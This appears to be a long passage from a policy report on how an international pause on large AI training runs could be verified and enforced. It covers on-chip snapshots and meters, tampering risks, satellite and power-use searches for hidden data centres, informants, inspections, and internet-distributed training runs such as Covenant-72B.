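Inspectors would therefore have to find out where the answers went. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed could help, because answers sent to another cluster would have to pass through it. Shavit's snapshots could also help. A thousand chips would log about 100 snapshots a day. If the chips were serving customers, the same weights should keep appearing until the company released an update, but in reinforcement learning the weights should keep changing, because the developer keeps sending new ones to the chips.

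Recomputation is also harder for reinforcement learning. Developers cannot commit to the training data in advance, because the model generates it during training, and Shavit saw no obvious solution. Baker and colleagues suggest checking separately that the developer did not generate the data in a way designed to fool inspectors. A pause authority would need a method like this to enforce a rule that counts the compute used to generate training data, as the EU's does.

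### Meters, licences and guarantee processors

If inspectors cannot tell what the operations are for, they can still limit the total number of operations with a meter in each chip and licences like those Aguirre proposes. This is called offline licensing because someone can deliver the digitally signed licence without connecting the chip to the internet. The licensing authority only needs to learn how much computing the owner wants to do.

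*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- Manufacturers could scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each able to shut down essential circuits. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one would be physically exposed.
- A separate "guarantee processor" could sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and check everything going in and out. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, take this approach. The enclosure is easier to protect, but anyone who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the checking would slow the chip.
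- Governments could use the counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers built the counters to find faults and owners can reach them through firmware.

A meter would restrict inference as well as training. It also cannot detect whether other chips are working on the same model, so a thousand chips with an allowance of 10^21 operations each could together reach MIRI's limit. A guarantee processor could in principle solve both problems, because it also monitors data transfers and could enforce more specific rules.

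Chips could also issue signed certificates stating which code and data produced a model. These certificates rely on confidential computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to anyone. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used it in a pilot to test a model while keeping both the model and the test questions private. The pilot showed that they could share secrets for a narrow purpose, but it did not show that the hardware would withstand an attack by a government.

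### What works now and what would take years

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are deployable now, but they don't cover companies that own their chips. Software that recognises training is deployable if the owner cooperates and near-term if the owner tries to evade it. On-chip metering still needs research and development. The least mature mechanisms, which include metering and cryptographic proof of training, are also the ones a treaty would need most.

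Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, according to an estimate the taxonomy cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies began now, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A pause before then would have to rely mainly on equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres.

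Work on that equipment has advanced since April. The taxonomy found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use and no systematic tests against disguised workloads. The trials described above now provide some of both.

| Method | What it needs | What inspectors could learn | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts | New firmware and secure keys in each chip | Hashes, then a pass or fail | Design |
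| Recomputation | A trusted cluster and saved checkpoints | A pass or fail | Exact replay of small runs |
| Gateway at the data centre's edge | Control of every outside connection | Hashes | Design |
| Probe on each chip's power supply | Access to the servers | Type of work, and possibly details of the model | Tests on a single H200 |
| Power meter for the building | A secure meter on the main supply | Rhythm and amount of power use | Simulation |
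| On-chip meter and licence | Mostly new chips | Operations used | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processor | New or modified servers | Whether the work follows agreed rules | No working prototype |

### Tampering

A chip's owner has unlimited time alone with it, and security features have often failed under such conditions. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot fix a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

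Shavit replies that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. A cheater would have to tamper with nearly every chip in a banned run, and random checks would probably find at least one. These checks do not help if the manufacturer built in the weakness, perhaps on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest taking random chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the published design, which would require chip companies to reveal a great deal.

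External devices avoid some of this trouble because the two sides can design simple ones together and replace faulty ones. But an owner can try to tamper with these devices too, so inspectors would need seals, cameras and regular visits.

### Trade secrets

A company's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and foreign inspectors would be obvious suspects if the weights leaked. Under most of the schemes, inspectors see only hashes and a pass or fail result. In the trusted cluster, the inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the developer would control the building and search people for storage devices as they left.

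Sensors are harder to make safe. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that attackers have used power and similar signals to reconstruct a model's architecture and even its weights, so a probe that takes millions of readings a second could be used for spying. One remedy is to analyse the readings inside a sealed device that can send out only an alarm. Another is to use the building-level meter, whose few readings a second contain far less information, though it would also give inspectors less evidence.

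### Abuse by governments

A system that can switch off a rival's illegal training run can also switch off the AI in that rival's hospitals or a critic's data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. They also suggest a form of licensing in which the owner's designated chips would issue the licences, and inspectors would see every request but could not refuse any.

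This arrangement would be easier for China or the United States to accept, because neither could shut down the other's computers. But a banned run could continue until one government persuaded or forced the other to stop it.

Shavit argues that the scheme is not coercive between countries, because it works only while each one keeps cooperating. A company cannot opt out if its own government imposes the scheme. Shavit would protect private citizens mainly by monitoring only specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers. That protection would weaken if the threshold had to fall low enough for ordinary graphics cards to reach it.

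## Satellite and power surveys: finding undeclared data centres

Registries and workload checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. To find the rest, a government would have to search for the buildings that house them. Researchers outside government have tried this on data centres that nobody was hiding. Their results give a rough idea of how large a data centre must be to stand out from other buildings.

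### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start from company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases, then look for each site in satellite images and local permit records. Unlike a warehouse or factory, an AI data centre has large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

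The fans also help them estimate how much computing goes on inside:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. But it gave 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken another type of cooling unit for towers. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

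The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged buildings to be running when satellite images showed coloured streaks from spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. But the project had begun with an official ceremony, so they already knew where to look.

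Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the two figures come from different counts. The 15% dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The 20.2 million is a later total. It is almost certainly also in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world's supply.

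The survey has since grown, covering an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The 90% confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 30% to 79%, so the survey might be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute.

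They miss some sites by choice, because they prioritise large ones and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They also warn that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Most of the largest sites hold about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a 100 MW site with similar chips could hold about 120,000.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on a project by Epoch AI, concludes that nobody should rely on company publications alone. It suggests satellite imagery as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements.

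### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI also attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies, without tracking individual chips. Its *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides the sales among buyers. For example, Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates split that half between companies, with about 21% of the revenue coming from Microsoft. Epoch AI then checks whether each share fits what the company spends on equipment.

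This method is good at showing who owns the most compute, but it would not reveal that a few thousand chips had gone missing from a company's stock. It also does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a separate Epoch AI database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many chips are in each country.

Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else, including smaller companies it can name. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the largest data centres in the world, and would be very hard to miss, but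 the same chips spread across a thousand buildings would be much harder to find.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten used equipment catalogues and surveys of American buildings to work out what a data centre of each size looks like from outside. The table's data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim and are probably too low for the largest size.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Visible cooling | Similar buildings | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
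|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few of the same size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Large data centres are easier to spot in satellite images than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Large cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of any kind, so a row of large towers beside such a small building stands out. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged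 air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Some large sites are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of the company's chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Electricity records offer a partly independent check. Most businesses use less power at night, whereas a data centre's load stays nearly flat. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 MW. Searching for flat loads above 10 MW would therefore give inspectors a list of places to check, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would expand that list to millions of customers in the United States alone.

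Heat can show whether a large site is running. In January 2026 the British company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Texas, which it said showed activity in the cooling systems and transformers (Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). Images like this could help confirm that a large data centre had powered down during a pause, but they would not show what a running site was computing.

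Smaller sites also leave fewer traces, because they generate less paperwork, buy less equipment and employ fewer people. A large data centre usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised parts besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a permanent system to monitor key points in the AI infrastructure for signs that someone is preparing a large run.

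The methods also differ in how much help they need from the suspected country. Satellites need none, aircraft need access to its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires its utilities to cooperate. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

### Clymer's classifier

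The claim that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW is based on a single experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program for recognising data centres in images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites behind these results, which makes a perfect score hard to interpret. If Clymer tested ten large sites, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have found all ten about 6% of the time. If he tested 100, the true miss rate is probably below 3%. The evidence on small sites is weaker, since a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

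They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. In a national search, these false alarms could matter more than the misses. At a rate of one in a thousand, inspectors would visit a thousand buildings that aren't data centres for every million scanned. Nuclear analysts face the same problem. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, say that no existing method can automatically determine from images whether a site is making nuclear weapons.

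Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one open study. They argue that the study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not to establish the smallest site a search could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. The limit also assumes that owners are not trying to hide their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

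### Which thresholds a search can police

One H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^26, a site with 1,000 about 10^25, and a site with 100 about 10^24. The table lists the smallest site that could reach each threshold within a year.

| Threshold | Where it appears | H100s needed | Power | Could a search from outside find the site? |
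|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 79,000 | 79 MW | Probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10^26 | SB 53 | 7,900 | 8 MW | Borderline |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Sanders–Casar pause | 790 | 0.8 MW | Unlikely |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | 79 | 0.08 MW | No |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of chips needed, while finishing sooner would increase it. Completing a run of 10^25 operations in 30 days, for example, would take about 9,600 H100s, close to the size that satellites can pick out. A search from outside could not prevent a secret run of 10^25 operations, but it could force the developer to use fewer chips and take longer.

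Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding sites large enough to break the hardware bans that Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose, which start at 10,000 H100s or more. The licensing and registration requirements start at 1,000 H100s or fewer, so enforcing them depends on tracking chips from the factory. The same is true of any ban on training runs at 10^25 operations or below.

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their study, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion is too optimistic if a government is hiding its site, but it may be too pessimistic if chip tracking works, because a developer could not get the chips for a secret data centre.

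The limit will also cover less over time if chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold each year. A 10 MW site with today's best chips holds about 12,000 H100-equivalents. In two years, a site with the same power could hold about 24,000 and look much the same from above. A hidden site could benefit only if its owner could still obtain new chips.

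### Informants

To find small sites, verifiers would depend heavily on people who know about them. If each of these insiders has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 99% for a site with 500 insiders and about 10% for a site with ten.

Rewards could raise these odds. At MIRI's 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give an informant 10% to 30% of the fine, so a fine equal to the chips' value would pay between $31 million and $94 million. That might persuade an employee of a private company to report a site. A government would not fine itself over its own secret site, so another country would have to offer the money, along with asylum like that in MIRI's draft.

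*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedents and should work well. The record in arms control is more mixed. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If each employee had had a 1% chance of talking each year, someone would have exposed the programme within a month.

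Informants can also be wrong or lie, so a tip can't count as proof unless someone can visit the site. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used his account to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. An Iranian opposition group revealed the undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed that it existed.

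### Inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand challenge inspections of each other's suspected sites since it took effect in 1997, but none did so in the first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The veto in MIRI's draft would be a further obstacle.

A country can also refuse a visit. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

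Routine visits let inspectors check data centres without accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its declared design, to make sure that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms with extra chips. Inspectors could also visit data centres whose owners say they contain no AI chips. If 280 inspectors, the number the IAEA had in 2021, each worked alone, they would need to make about five visits each per year to cover all 1,325 data centres above 10 MW annually. Covering 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW would take more than 100 visits each.

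### State intelligence

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres without the other country's consent. Wasil and colleagues class such methods as "national technical means", the arms-control term for monitoring that needs little or no access to the suspected country. The best-known success of these methods came during the 1960 US presidential election, when Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Images from the Corona spy satellites gave President Eisenhower strong evidence that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, but he kept the evidence secret to protect the programme.

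The same secrecy would cause trouble in a pause, because a government that accuses another of cheating has to convince the other members. Researchers who use open sources can publish what they find. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists has spent more than 20 years counting the world's nuclear weapons from budgets, treaty declarations, freedom of information requests and satellite images. His work benefits from agreements that require governments to disclose what they have.

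The speed of detection may be a bigger problem. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second Iranian enrichment plant, at Fordow, which American officials said they had been watching for years. The plant was not yet running, so the delay did little harm. A secret data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations less than ten months after opening. Construction gives some additional warning at large sites, but almost none at a site that fits in a shipping container. The large site at Horinger took 20 months from the first land clearing until a building was running.

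## Covenant-72B: training one model across the internet

Satellites can find a large training run because its chips normally sit together in a very large building. A run split among many small sites would be much harder to see. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that at least 70 participants had trained over the internet. Its abilities are years behind the frontier, but its developers say the training run was the largest of its kind.

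### Why large runs normally use one site

Developers usually divide a run by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. After processing a small batch, each group has a list of changes, one for every parameter. The groups average their lists before taking the next step so that their copies stay the same. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers put thousands of chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables because the groups have to exchange these lists at every step.

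The lists are long. With 72 billion parameters and 16 bits for each change, sending one list over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take:

72 × 10^9 × 16 ÷ 10^8 = 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours

A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed.

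### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets the groups exchange changes much less often. It works in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
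4. The groups average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every group takes the updated model and begins the next round.

If θ stands for the parameters at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₖ for those that the k groups end up with, then:

average change = [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θₖ − θ)] ÷ k

Douillard and colleagues tried this with eight groups and a 150-million-parameter model that had already had some ordinary training. The groups shared their changes to the model once every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, of 15.02, which was better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same data and compute. A single group reached 14.72 by training for eight times as many steps, but this took eight times as long.

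Developers can also shrink each message. Covenant AI's method sends only the largest 1/64 of the changes, rounds each to two bits, and saves what it left out to add to a later message. The company reports a 146-fold reduction, which would cut the 3.2 hours in the example to 79 seconds. But its published settings imply that it measured the reduction from 32-bit numbers. Starting from 16-bit numbers, the reduction is about 73-fold, and the message would take nearly 160 seconds.

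Each group still needs enough chips in one place to hold and train a whole copy of the model. DiLoCo therefore replaces one big cluster with several smaller ones, and the size of the model determines how small they can be.

### What is lost as groups multiply

Averaging works less well with more groups, because each group trains its copy of the model on different data and the copies change in slightly different ways. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training models of nine sizes, with the groups synchronising every 30 steps. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training.

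| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The loss shrinks as models grow, and with two groups it disappears. But error falls so slowly with compute that even 1% is expensive to win back. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which N is the number of parameters and M the number of groups:

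error ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Going from one group to eight raises the error by 2.4%. Offsetting that would take about 28% more parameters. Since the researchers gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, the data would also have to grow by 28%, and the compute by a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.5 from the same experiments and calculates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single site. No experiment has come near that number of groups. The formula also applies the same percentage loss to models of every size, but the measurements show that larger models lose less, so six times may be too high for a very large model.

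### How Covenant AI ran the training

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are as fast as about 18 H100s, so even the smallest peer had slightly more computing power than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would let people own unregistered. According to a competitor, renting such a machine cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, which is too expensive for most hobbyists.

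In each round, the peers trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes and updating the model, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The published settings imply that utilisation was much lower, because the chips reached only about a quarter of their peak speed while computing. No more than 20 peers could contribute to a round, and on average 16.9 did. At least 70 took part at some point. At times fewer joined than planned, so the developers had to lengthen the schedule.

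The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's connection speeds, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Under the published settings, one peer's message is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at the upload limit would take 143 seconds, and each peer also had to download every other peer's message. The limits may apply to each chip rather than each peer, in which case the run needed far better connections than most homes have.

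Strangers can cheat, so a program called Gauntlet scored each peer's work. It checked whether the peer's changes made the model predict better, and whether they helped more on the data assigned to that peer than on other data. A peer that copied someone else's work would tend to fail the second test. Bittensor, a blockchain network, used its own cryptocurrency to pay the peers whose work scored well.

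The peers trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of MIRI's proposed limit and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The length of the rounds and the number of peers imply that the run took around 80 days. A thousand H100s in one building could have done the same work in two weeks at 40% utilisation.

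Training Covenant-72B was legal everywhere. MIRI's draft would have required inspectors at the facility, but the run used dozens of facilities, whose owners joined and left as they liked.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared the pre-trained model with two models trained in ordinary data centres: Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the research group LLM360. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

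| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun means) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
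| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests and came close on two more. Its average was 69.6%, against 71.3% for Llama 2 and 69.3% for K2. Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model into a chatbot without using the network. The chatbot solved 26% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 11% for Llama 2's chatbot, but did worse on two reasoning tests.

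Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, so Covenant-72B nearly matched it with 57% of the compute. Covenant-72B also had nearly three more years of better data and methods to draw on, so the comparison makes it look more efficient than it was. If those improvements had reduced the compute needed threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier models, a data centre in 2026 could have matched Llama 2 with about a twentieth of its compute. Splitting the run probably explains some of the gap between that figure and 57%. The formula from Charles and colleagues, extended to 20 groups, implies a loss of about half the compute, which is likely too pessimistic for a model this large. The rest of the gap may reflect Covenant AI's choice of data and its inexperience compared with the leading laboratories.

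The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. The model was unusual because it was trained across the internet.

### Earlier and later runs

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on up to 112 H100s contributed by participants it had approved. The H100s synchronised only once every 100 steps, but each synchronisation took 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing. Covenant AI's model was seven times the size, but each exchange took about a seventh as long.

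Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to post-train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. This method suits machines in different places because most of them only write answers for the model to learn from, and they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines or groups of machines took part, and the ones writing answers used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although they could not tell whether the distributed training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster.

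Orion-100B, a later run by the company Macrocosmos, had more parameters than Covenant-72B but used far less compute. Macrocosmos split each copy of the 100-billion-parameter model across 16 separate chips and ran three copies at once on 48 A100s in five American data centres. In the company's own report, *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the training speed at about 65% of what the same chips would achieve side by side. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10^20 operations, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total, so it tested the system but did not produce a useful model. Another company, 0G, says it demonstrated its own training framework on a model with 107 billion parameters in 2025.

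Google has a different reason for developing these methods. In a very large cluster some chip is always failing, and one failure can halt all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each group of chips works at its own pace and sends its changes to a central program, which does not wait for groups that are late or broken. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system with eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training adapted to cope with failures. Models with up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in a single run.

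This makes a run harder to stop as well as more reliable. If inspectors shut down one site, the others can carry on.

| Run | Year | Who supplied the chips | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Anyone with eight B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Largest Decoupled DiLoCo test with a trillion tokens | 2026 | Google | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
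| Orion-100B | 2026 | Macrocosmos, which rented them | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, reported in April that Bittensor's members had announced plans to train a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, in May. If the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 55 years at Covenant-72B's average speed. A mixture-of-experts model would need far fewer operations, but the network would still have to grow enormously.

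### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

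Epoch AI doubts that it will happen this decade. Enough chips exist, but volunteers would have to pool a very large number of them. Folding@home, which borrowed people's computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The machines in the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that training networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

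Both comparisons are generous. Folding@home's computers did not have to keep a shared model synchronized, and Bitcoin pays its participants far more reliably than any training network does. The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, but details Lidin and colleagues later published imply an average of about 7 × 10^16.

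A pause sets a fixed or falling threshold, so a network could cross it long before reaching the frontier. If these runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^24 operations within three months and 10^25 by about March 2027. Orion-100B did not continue that trend, and other open developers have used ordinary clusters for larger runs. In September 2026, for example, the Marin project began training a model that will take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times Covenant-72B's total, on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)).

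### Company-run and volunteer-run training

Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates mix up two kinds of training that use similar methods. They call training distributed when one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised when a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge.

Companies already train single models across several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, mainly because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates how far this could scale. Its design has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, about a hundred times as many as the largest training run at the time.

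The design does not need DiLoCo. The sites would exchange changes at every step, about once every five seconds, through 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

None of this would be hard to find. The smallest site would use 30 times the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's program began to recognise data centres in satellite images, and the owner would need permits to lay cable across several states. Even the smallest site would exceed the revoked executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The rules of a pause would only have to count all the chips working on one model together, wherever they are. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power,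 because these are simpler to run and can use any training method.

Volunteer-run training is harder to govern because inspectors may find no large site and no company to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues warn that there might be no way to shut down a network whose participants coordinate directly with each other, though they add that no training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Covenant-72B's training wasn't fully decentralised either. A company designed the run, Gauntlet's operators decided whose work to accept, and all the peers exchanged their changes through storage run by one American firm, Cloudflare. An authority could have approached the company, the operators or Cloudflare.

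Removing Covenant AI might not have been enough to stop its projects. The company left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. According to BlockEden.xyz, other members used the published code to restart the three projects it had run.

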